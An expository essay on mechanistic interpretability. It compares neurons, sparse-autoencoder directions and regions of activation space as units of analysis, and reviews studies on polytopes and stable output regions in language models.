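# Stable regions of activation space as units of analysis in neural network interpretability

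## Activation space and the search for a unit of analysis

Interpretability research aims to explain how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that describes the internal states and calculations behind a given behaviour. Its unit of analysis is the kind of thing inside the network that researchers describe and give a role to. Early work mostly used single neurons, while more recent work mostly uses directions in the space of the network's internal states. Some researchers now propose regions of that space instead, and many of them look for "stable" regions, though "stable" has three different meanings in this literature.

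### From a sentence to a prediction

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" to Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion parameters. Its top prediction for the next word was "quiet". Qwen2-0.5B is a transformer, like most current language models, so the steps from prompt to prediction are much the same in those models.

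The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Qwen2-0.5B that vector is a list of 896 numbers. The vectors then pass through 24 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "very" can take up something about the house and the street. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that a vector entering layer ℓ as h(ℓ−1) leaves it as

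h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the vector after attention has made its addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation this way, leaving out some rescaling steps. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and token position, such as the 896 numbers at the token "very" after the first layer. A layer's activation space is the space of all vectors its activations could be, and here it has 896 dimensions. Ordinary text reaches only some points in this space. A researcher can reach the others by overwriting an activation with a chosen vector and running the remaining layers.

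The model computes its prediction from the activation at the last position after the last layer. It multiplies this activation by a table of weights called the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the 151,936 entries in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j.

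If the prompt ends in "in" instead of "very", the top prediction changes from "quiet" to "a". Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the two runs have identical activations at the earlier positions and differ only in the vectors at the final position. The problem of units is how to describe the difference between two such vectors in terms a person can use.

### Why single neurons disappointed

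The simplest way to interpret an activation vector is to read its coordinates one at a time. There is little reason to expect this to work in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible transformation to a set of word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different coordinates. Reading single coordinates is more likely to work in the hidden layer of an MLP. Each coordinate there is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and a feature of the input might well line up with one of them.

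Single neurons sometimes detect a single feature. Image classifiers contain neurons that detect curves, for example. Neuroscientists worked for about a century on the assumition that brains should be explained cell by cell, and they had successes such as finding cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) recount that history in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, then show that some neurons respond to several different kinds of input. Neuron 233 in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations,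 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. We learn very little from knowing that such a neuron is active, and an explanation built from many of them soon becomes unreadable.

### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input worth tracking. The network gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions be slightly less than perpendicular. A neuron's axis then partly overlaps with many feature directions, so the neuron responds to all of those features.

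"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximates the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the weight matrix W and offset b are learned. When all five features were usually present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It began to store additional features, in directions that were not perpendicular, when the features were sparse, meaning mostly absent.

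Sparsity matters because features that are active together can interfere with each other. Suppose five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along A, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. An offset of −0.31 followed by a ReLU reduces A's reading to 0.69 and sets the rest to zero. If A and C, two places along, are both present at strength 1, the direction between them, B, reads 0.62 before the offset and 0.31 after it, while A and C partly cancel and both end at zero. The output then indicates B, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. Superposition is useful only if such interference is rare, though a space of 896 dimensions has far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than a circle does.

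Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Polysemanticity is thus a reason to look for a unit other than the neuron, but it does not establish that the unit must be a direction.

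### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Directions became the usual unit of analysis, based on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the extent of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the sentence "dogs jump". If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for the sentence is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The researchers also point out that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would receive the same vector. A separate direction for every combination of word and role could distinguish the two sentences, but the researchers doubt that language models do this, since the models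 would have to learn a very large number of concept vectors.

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the amount of it present in x (zero or more), and b is a constant vector. There are many more directions than dimensions, so the same activation could be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. To select one, training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the sum of the f values, so that most f values come out as zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion recorded activations, and studied in detail a run that learned 4,096 directions. To label a direction, a person or another language model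 reads the texts on which its f value is high and looks for what they have in common.

Many of the resulting features are much easier to name than neurons, and changing some of them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way. Researchers have also released trained SAEs for several open models, which has made directions the convenient choice as well as the standard one. But what an SAE can find is limited by its assumptions, which Rumbelow (2026) lists in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*: every activation is a sum of a few features, every feature is a direction, and the number of features is fixed in advance. Training the same SAE from another random seed also changes which features it learns. Black and colleagues showed that direction alone does not determine how an activation affects the rest of the network. When they scaled up a hidden activation produced by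 a picture of a cougar, without changing its direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

### Regions as a rival unit

A region here is a set of activations that an explanation treats alike. Explanations based on directions describe an activation by how much of each property it contains, while those based on regions describe it by where it is. The two kinds of description also combine differently, since, as Rumbelow notes, being near regions A and B does not make an activation a sum of A and B.

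There are three ways of drawing the borders, and they give different regions.

Researchers can divide activation space into regions according to the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, each fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons makes the output a linear function of the input plus a constant. All the inputs that produce the same pattern form a linear region, or polytope. Black and colleagues proposed polytopes, and groups of neighbouring polytopes, as the units of explanation.

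Activation space can also be divided into regions where the model's output stays nearly constant. Janiak and colleagues look for regions in which a small change to the activation barely changes the output, with abrupt changes at the edges. The output forms a plateau along a path through such a region. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes.

Researchers can also define regions by where observed activations lie, ignoring the network's output. They record activations from a large body of text and partition them into groups of near neighbours. Rumbelow does this, as do Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *From Directions to Regions*, explicitly argues for moving the unit of analysis from isolated global directions to local regions. These regions depend on the text as well as on the network.

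### Three senses of "stable"

A region has output stability if small changes to an activation inside it barely change the model's output. It is reproducible if researchers find it again when they rerun the analysis with another random seed, data order or sample. Distance-structure stability is how well the pattern of distances between activations persists when measured on different subsets of the coordinates or the data.

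In *Geometric Stability*, for example, Raju (2026) splits the coordinates of a set of activations into two random halves, computes the distance between every pair of activations using each half separately, and checks whether the two halves rank the pairs in the same order. The score is the average rank correlation over many such splits, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none.

A region may be stable in one sense and unstable in the others. Raju rotated a set of activations, which leaves every distance in the full space unchanged, and the distance-structure score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero because the rotation redistributed the information among the coordinates. If one rotated the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that follow, the model's outputs and their sensitivity to small changes would stay the same, so output stability can survive when distance-structure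 stability collapses. Reproducibility is separate from both. In Rumbelow's method, the first activation in an unoccupied area becomes the fixed centre of a new region, so shuffling the data moves the borders even though the model is unchanged. A grouping could also recur on every run and still mix activations that lead to quite different next tokens, because the method doesn't use the model's output to draw the borders.

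### What a unit has to do

Three criteria recur in the arguments about neurons, directions and regions. Researchers should be able to find a unit again. The unit should play a part in the network's computation, so that changing it changes what the network does. And a person should be able to say what it stands for. Barez and colleagues list five dimensions for judging interpretability methods, and three of them (stability, causal validity and human interpretability) correspond closely to these criteria. The other two are how accurately a method assigns credit to the parts it identifies and how much of the behaviour those parts account for.

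Neurons meet two of the three demands. Neuron 233 of a trained model can always be found in the same place, and it feeds directly into the next layer, but it responds to both dog noses and metal poles, which have no clear meaning in common. SAE directions are easier to interpret than neurons but harder to find again. Whether regions can meet all three demands at once is disputed. Regions whose borders follow the network's function or output are tied to its computation by definition, but a person may or may not be able to name what lies inside them. Regions drawn from observed activations are easier to label because they come with example texts, but this method doesn't guarantee that the network uses their borders.

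## Linear regions and regions of constant output

The network's own computation determines the borders of both the linear regions of Black and colleagues and the regions of constant output that Janiak and colleagues look for. Linear regions have exact borders, but there are extremely many of them. Researchers can locate regions of constant output only by experiment.

### How neurons divide a space

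Take a layer with two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

n₂ = ReLU(x − y)

Let the output be n₁ + 2n₂. Neuron n₁ is on wherever x + y is greater than 1, so its border is the line x + y = 1. The border of n₂ is the line x = y. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four pieces, each with a different formula for the output.

| n₁ | n₂ | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
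| off | off | x + y ≤ 1 and x ≤ y | 0 |
| on | off | x + y > 1 and x ≤ y | x + y − 1 |
| off | on | x + y ≤ 1 and x > y | 2x − 2y |
| on | on | x + y > 1 and x > y | 3x − y − 1 |

At the point (2, 1) both neurons are on and the output is 4. Increasing x by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, as it would anywhere else in that piece. In the piece where only n₁ is on, the same step adds 0.1. The formulas on the two sides of a border agree there, so the output doesn't jump. Crossing a border therefore changes which formula the network applies but may hardly change the output.

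Neurons in later layers add borders that bend. For example, a neuron in the next layer might be on when n₁ + 2n₂ is greater than 1. Its border follows the line x + y = 2 where only n₁ is on. The border turns at (1, 1) to follow 3x − y = 2, where n₁ and n₂ are both on, and again at (0.75, 0.25) to follow 2x − 2y = 1, where only n₂ is on. It never enters the piece where n₁ and n₂ are both off, since n₁ + 2n₂ is zero there. The new border splits each of the other three pieces in two, so the plane now has seven pieces.

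Each piece is a linear region, or polytope. It is identified by a string of digits, which Black and colleagues call a spline code, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The code can begin at any layer. The neurons from layer L onwards divide the activation space at the input to layer L, so the polytopes there describe how the rest of the network processes a hidden activation. The codes of two adjoining polytopes differ in a single digit, and the network applies nearly the same function in both unless the corresponding neuron has unusually large weights. The number of digits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats two activations.

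### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues started from the problem that a researcher with a complete list of a layer's feature directions still could not predict what the next layer will do, because each combination of features interferes in its own way and pushes a different set of neurons over their thresholds. In the five-feature example, A and C together produce a reading for B that neither produces alone. This problem does not arise inside a polytope, where the network is a single linear function and the effects of adding or scaling activations are predictable.

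They proposed using groups of neighbouring polytopes on which the network applies similar functions as the unit of analysis. They did not expect a single polytope to stand for a concept. On their account, a direction is polysemantic when it overlaps with several such groups, each with a single meaning. They called this approach the polytope lens and tested it on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small, both of which were already old and small in 2022.

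To find out whether such groups have single meanings, the researchers clustered activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and does not require their number to be set in advance. For GPT2-small, they recorded all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer at six evenly spaced tokens from each 1,024-token text, excluding the first 100 tokens. For InceptionV1, they recorded every channel at one fixed position in the image. Most clusters appeared to have one meaning. Some in InceptionV1 contained particular types of animal, and some in GPT2-small contained DNA sequences or words for particular emotional states.

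Black and colleagues got similar results when they discarded the activations and clustered only the spline codes by Hamming distance. A cluster in an early layer of GPT2-small grouped "http" with "https". In later layers, one cluster contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials, and others contained references to figures and tables, decimal points, or spans of time. This result bears most directly on polytopes because it shows that the on/off patterns alone carry enough information to group similar texts. They acknowledged that it is less surprising than it sounds, because a full code confines an activation to a small part of the space and so preserves much of the information in the activation.

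These experiments give weaker support to the claim that groups of polytopes have single meanings where directions do not. Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT2-small using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few directions. These directions were largely monosemantic too, as were directions they found in InceptionV1. The researchers concluded that both models use directions to some extent. They labelled the clusters by reading examples and reported that a majority were monosemantic, but gave no score that would allow a comparison with directions. Some labels were tentative, such as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

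In the online discussion of the work by Black and colleagues, a reader pointed out that a network would be expected to produce similar activations for similar inputs whatever its units are, so clusters of whole activations would be meaningful even if polytopes explained nothing. As a harder test, the reader suggested projecting the activations onto one polysemantic direction and checking whether the resulting numbers form separate clusters, each with its own meaning.

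Black and colleagues told another reader that the "one thing" a small region means could be a combination of features. For example, a region could contain pictures of ducks on sunny days, even though a person would want to explain the duck and the sunshine separately. Clustering cannot separate them, because it assigns each activation to a single group.

### Where the borders are dense

Black and colleagues also predicted that polytope borders would be denser between activations with different meanings. A network needs nonlinearities to suppress interference between features and to separate classes that a linear function cannot separate, so training should concentrate borders where they perform these functions.

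They tested the prediction on pairs of images in InceptionV1. For each pair, they computed border density by dividing the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two activations. Dividing by distance is necessary because activations for images of different classes are further apart, and a longer path would cross more borders even if the borders were spread evenly. In the trained network, border density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but the untrained network showed no such pattern.

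The difference is statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶) but small. It was larger in layers closer to the output, which fits the prediction, since early layers respond to lines and curves that carry little information about an image's class. When the researchers moved gradually from one image's activation to another's, border density was highest where the predicted class kept changing, though they described this trend as relatively weak. Border density therefore has some relation to meaning, but a researcher could not use it to find the edge of a concept.

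Their remaining prediction was that an activation scaled up or down without changing direction would keep its meaning until it crossed a zone of dense borders. When Black and colleagues scaled activations down, they found such a zone about halfway between the original activation and the origin in the two examples they plotted. When they scaled activations up, the borders became sparser, yet the predicted class still changed often. Border density therefore failed to mark the change from cougar to cheetah as an activation grew, which was one of the observations that motivated the polytope lens. The researchers described the prediction as only partly supported.

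Applying the idea to transformers raises further problems. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, so the borders blur because neurons don't switch cleanly between on and off. Attention multiplies quantities from different token positions, so the polytopes at one position depend on the activations at others. Transformers also rescale the residual stream vector to a roughly constant length each time a layer reads from it. One reader argued that this should favour directions over polytopes, because rescaling preserves a direction but could move an activation into another polytope. Black and colleagues agreed that this was reasonable, but added that if every border passed through the origin, the polytopes would extend outwards without limit and would amount to directions anyway.

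The same reader's more basic objection was that people who interpret directions do not assume the network is linear. They look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear step and treat the step as computing the second set from the first. Polytopes exactly describe the function of every ReLU network, even one with random weights, so their exactness does not show that they help anyone understand it. Black and colleagues themselves said they were not sure that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

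### The problem of numbers

The most obvious drawback of linear regions as units of analysis is their number. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, or more than a million for 20 neurons. Not every pattern necessarily corresponds to a region, but *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the mathematics, notes that even a single layer can have close to 2ⁿ regions.

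Depth increases the number of regions that a given number of neurons can produce. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues proved this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). For a ReLU network with n₀ inputs and L layers of n neurons each, where n is at least n₀, the largest possible number of regions is at least

⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)].

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With two inputs and three layers of eight neurons, the formula gives 4⁴ × (1 + 8 + 28), or 9,472 regions. If the same 24 neurons formed a single layer, their borders would be 24 straight lines, which can cut a plane into at most 301 regions.

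These figures are the maximum over all choices of weights, and real networks seem to fall far short of it. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They expected the total number of regions to stay far below the exponential maximum after training, and their experiments were consistent with this.

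This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Even when the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, a language model has a great many of them, and Hanin and Rolnick also found that the average distance to the nearest border shrinks as neurons are added. In a large network, an explanation that held only inside one polytope might cover little more than the activation a researcher started with.

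Black and colleagues dealt with the large number of polytopes by clustering spline codes, so that an explanation would refer to groups of polytopes. But the edges of these groups depend on the clustering algorithm, its settings and the sample of texts. Clustering therefore gives up part of the appeal of polytopes, which is that the network's function determines their borders.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that counting regions does not by itself make a network interpretable. They give regions meanings by starting from the model's vocabulary. The unembedding gives token j the score w_j·z + b_j, where z is the final activation. All the activations for which token j scores highest form a region with flat sides. To see its geometry, take the squared distance from z to the point ½w_j and subtract b_j + ¼‖w_j‖². The result is

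‖z‖² − (w_j·z + b_j),

so the highest-scoring token is the one with the smallest adjusted distance. The space therefore divides up much like a map in which every address belongs to its nearest post office, except that each post office has its own head start. Mathematicians call this a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these regions, or as several of them joined together. This gives one region for each vocabulary entry, each with a name. But an activation can move far within the region for "quiet" while the probability of "quiet" rises from slightly above that of any other entry to almost 1, so knowing which region an activation is in doesn't show whether the output is stable there.

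### Interpolating between two activations

Janiak and colleagues measured output stability by moving gradually from one activation to another. They took two prompts, p_A and p_B, and recorded the activation at the last token after the first layer in each case. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the model on p_A again, but replaced its activation at that point with

A + α(B − A),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the model runs normally on p_A, and at α = 1 it continues from B. They used 50 evenly spaced values of α and let the remaining layers run each time.

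As the output they used the residual stream vector at the last position after the last layer, just before the unembedding. If F is the calculation that the remaining layers perform, with the earlier tokens of p_A in place, then the distance the output has moved is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

The researchers plotted the relative distance, d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every pair of prompts. They summarised each curve by its maximum slope. If the output changes at a constant rate, the curve is a straight line and its maximum slope is 1, the lowest value possible. Two plateaus with a boundary between them produce a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

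A toy response makes the measure easier to read. Suppose the output moves in one direction, by an amount that follows the logistic function

s(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(α − 0.5))),

where a larger k means a more abrupt change. The relative distance is then [s(α) − s(0)] / [s(1) − s(0)].

| α | Relative distance, k = 4 | Relative distance, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
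| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logistic function is steepest at α = 0.5, where its slope is k/4. Dividing by s(1) − s(0), which is 0.76 for k = 4 and almost exactly 1 for k = 20, gives maximum slopes of about 1.3 and 5. With k = 20, 76 percent of the change happens in the middle fifth of the path, compared with 26 percent when k = 4. When plotted, the k = 20 curve would show two plateaus with a boundary between them, while the k = 4 curve would look nearly straight.

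### Similar and dissimilar prompts

Janiak and colleagues first tried six hand-written pairs on Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair were identical except for the last token. They considered three pairs dissimilar. One was the pair about the house at the end of the street, ending in "very" or "in", and the other two were:

- "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he was" or "had", with the predictions "late" and "been"
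- "And then she picked up the phone to call her" or "him", with the predictions "mom" and a full stop

They considered the other three similar:

- "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" or "dust"
- "In the quiet library, students flipped through pages of" or "in"
- "The hiker reached the peak and admired the breathtaking" or "spectacular"

For the dissimilar pairs, the curves were flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. Heimersheim and Mendel had already seen this pattern in GPT-2. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions changed in much the same way, so the jump in the output vector corresponded to a change in the model's prediction. For the similar pairs, the curves were nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one.

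The flat stretches are good evidence of plateaus, since the output moves very little near A compared with the middle of the path. The conclusion about similar pairs is much less secure, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change. If the toy output moved a hundred times as far, the numbers in the table would be the same. A nearly straight curve could therefore mean either that A and B are on one plateau, where the output hardly changes, or that the output changes a great deal at a steady rate and no plateau exists.

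Untrained models with random weights also gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues took this as evidence that such models have no stable regions, although they took the same shape elsewhere as a sign of a shared region. Comparing the values of d(1) would help to distinguish the two cases, but they plotted only relative distances. The output should move much less between "mist" and "dust" than between "very" and "in".

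The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs also became weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggested that more capable models make more precise predictions and therefore distinguish even very similar prompts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is right, two prompts that share a region in a small model could occupy different regions in a larger one, so the regions would not correspond to a fixed human judgement of similarity.

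In a further analysis of Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs of prompts by maximum slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. They presented this as evidence that stable regions correspond to meaning. But one of the low-slope pairs is "Oak then struck up 'Jockey to the" and "The sale of big furniture barely paid the", which share little except the final "the". After only one layer, the activation at "the" may still depend mostly on the word itself. The two activations would then be close together, and almost any smooth response is nearly linear over a short enough path. The result shows that the test distinguishes between final tokens, but not that stable regions correspond to meaning.

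### Model size and training

To go beyond hand-written examples, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books. They tested two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, larger models had a sharper median curve and a higher median maximum slope.

They also tested the two OLMo models at different stages of training. The curves were nearly straight before training and became steadily sharper as the models processed more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), a workshop version of the study, called the experiments preliminary and suggested that the regions might contribute to error correction, in which later layers suppress small disturbances.

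A sharper median curve can have several causes. Models might develop more regions, so that more of the random pairs cross a boundary, or existing boundaries might become narrower. The jumps might also begin to occur at similar values of α in different pairs, since averaging over jumps at scattered positions produces a smooth curve even when every individual curve is abrupt. This last possibility cannot explain the rise in maximum slope, because the researchers measured the slope of each curve before taking the median.

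The earlier tokens always come from p_A. The two prompts in a hand-written pair share those tokens, so at α = 1 the model does exactly what it would do on p_B. In a random pair the earlier tokens differ, so at α = 1 the later layers combine an activation from one text with the context of another. A plateau at that end of the path surrounds a state that no ordinary prompt produced. The curves for random pairs still show how the layers respond to large changes, but only the end at α = 0 shows how stable the output is around a natural activation in its own context.

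Replacing the activation after the first layer also leaves the most layers to flatten small differences. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the procedure after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

### Two-dimensional slices

A path between two activations can show that a boundary exists but not what shape it has. To see more, Janiak and colleagues took three activations, A, B and C, from OLMo-7B and looked at the plane that passes through them. They created new activations with the formula

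X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point on the line through A and B closest to C. They let α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the picture extends a little beyond the three activations in every direction.

For each X, they measured the distance from the model's output to the outputs for A, B and C. They divided each distance by its largest value in the slice and used the results to set the amounts of red, green and blue, so that a point whose output is close to A's has a lot of red. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed to 2,750 billion tokens, patches of solid colour appeared and the transitions between them became narrow. In some slices, a patch seemed to split in two during training.

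The slices are the clearest sign that these regions have a size and shape, and that the jumps are not peculiar to single paths. However, each slice shows only two dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space, so a patch that looks wide in one slice may be narrow in other directions. The researchers also rescaled the distances within each slice, so the pictures cannot show whether the total change in the output grew or shrank during training.

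### How large the regions are

To compare the size of stable regions with that of polytopes, Janiak and colleagues took each pair of prompts and counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between α = 0 and α = 1. A gate in Qwen2 is an MLP unit whose value controls how much of another signal passes through, and its change from negative to positive is roughly like a ReLU neuron switching on. Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, although the path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions.

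This number is far too low as a count of polytope borders. It covers only 4,864 of the more than 116,000 gates in the model's 24 layers, and it leaves out any gate that flips and then flips back. The researchers therefore called it a weak lower bound.

But the count does not show where along the path the gates flipped. The two ends lie in different stable regions and produce different outputs, so many last-layer gates might change sign where the output jumps, and the flat stretches could contain far fewer borders than the total suggests. A better test would compare two points on the same plateau and count the flips in every layer between them. If hundreds of gates changed sign while the output stayed nearly constant, the region would contain many polytopes. This result is likely given Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the nearest border gets closer as networks grow, though they proved it for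 ReLU networks with random weights. In their discussion, Janiak and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence about size was indirect and that they had not estimated the number or size of the regions.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 study were small. Janiak and colleagues mentioned similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but called Gemma a notable exception. They did not explain the exception or say which version of Gemma they had tried.

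Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus using a procedure that avoids some of these problems. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, then measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved, without dividing by the distance at the end of the path. Their results held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-1.7B, so plateaus do occur in at least one Gemma model.

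The same work shows that a relative measure can hide large differences in how strongly directions affect the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim originally planned to use a single threshold to decide when an activation had left its plateau. They had to abandon this because some directions affected the output far more than others, by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by the change in the model's predicted probabilities. Instead, they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half of the smaller of the two maximum responses. Absolute distance therefore shows how strong a response is, but where a plateau ends still depends on the researcher's choice of threshold.

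Janiak and colleagues also did not compare these results with artificial activations, so they could not tell whether the flat stretches and jumps are specific to the activations that real text produces. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It found a barrier between pairs of natural activations but not between pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics.

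## How layers create flat regions and sharp boundaries

Regions are more convincing units of analysis if researchers can identify the parts of a model that produce them, and more convincing still if moving an activation between regions changes the output as expected. Much of the work on both points measures how a layer changes the distance between nearby activations. A layer helps to flatten the output when it brings them closer together and helps to create a boundary when it pushes them apart.

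### Measuring sensitivity with the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a function at a point is the table of its partial derivatives there. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes:

J_ij = ∂f_i / ∂x_j.

For a small change δ in the input, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f at x. J therefore describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction from x.

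The earlier example with two ReLU neurons had the output n₁ + 2n₂. Its Jacobian is [3, −1] where both neurons are on, [1, 1] where only n₁ is on, and [0, 0] where both are off. Changing x alone therefore affects the output three times as much where both neurons are on as where only n₁ is on, but increasing x and y by 0.1 each adds 0.2 in both regions. Sensitivity depends on both the starting point and the direction of the change. Researchers often reduce the Jacobian to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is convenient but discards information about direction. The norms for these three regions are 3.2, 1.4 and 0.

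An MLP adds its update to the residual stream, so the Jacobian of this step is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the MLP's Jacobian. If J is zero, the step leaves the difference between two activations unchanged. The difference shrinks only if the two updates differ in a way that partly cancels it.

### The source of plateaus in GPT-2 Large

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source of plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They interpolated between the activations of prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". Janiak and colleagues had used a similar test, but Shinkle and Heimersheim followed a curved path that kept the vectors from becoming unusually short, and recorded the residual stream after every later layer. At each layer they computed

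d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where A and B are the activations that the two original prompts produce at that layer. The value is 0 at A and 1 at B.

The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer made the curve a little flatter near the ends and steeper in between. Starting the interpolation in an earlier layer also gave a sharper curve at the end of the model. With a fixed number of layers between interpolation and recording, earlier layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than later ones, but plateaus still formed late in the model.

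Replacing each MLP's output at every step of the path with its average over all the steps, which kept the MLP's contribution constant along the path, made the plateaus disappear. Doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect, which suggests that the MLPs were responsible for the plateaus.

The setup favours the MLPs, however, because the prompts differ only in the last token, so the vectors at all earlier positions are identical at every step. Attention can vary only in how much it takes from each position and in what it takes from the last position. It might contribute more if the prompts differed in several places. Finlayson and colleagues, who worked with newer models, also report that the MLPs are mainly responsible for the error correction they observed.

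Another possible cause was LayerNorm, the step that rescales a vector before it enters the MLP. A change of fixed size turns a short vector more than a long one, and the vectors became shorter near the boundary, so LayerNorm could have increased the sensitivity there. But the curves were almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so plateaus can exist without it. LayerNorm may still have a role in ordinary models, since the altered version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and further training may have moved that role to other components.

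Shinkle and Heimersheim then computed the Frobenius norm of each MLP's Jacobian along the path. The norm peaked where the output changed fastest. The peaks became narrower in deeper layers, partly because earlier layers had already pulled most of the evenly spaced points towards one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary.

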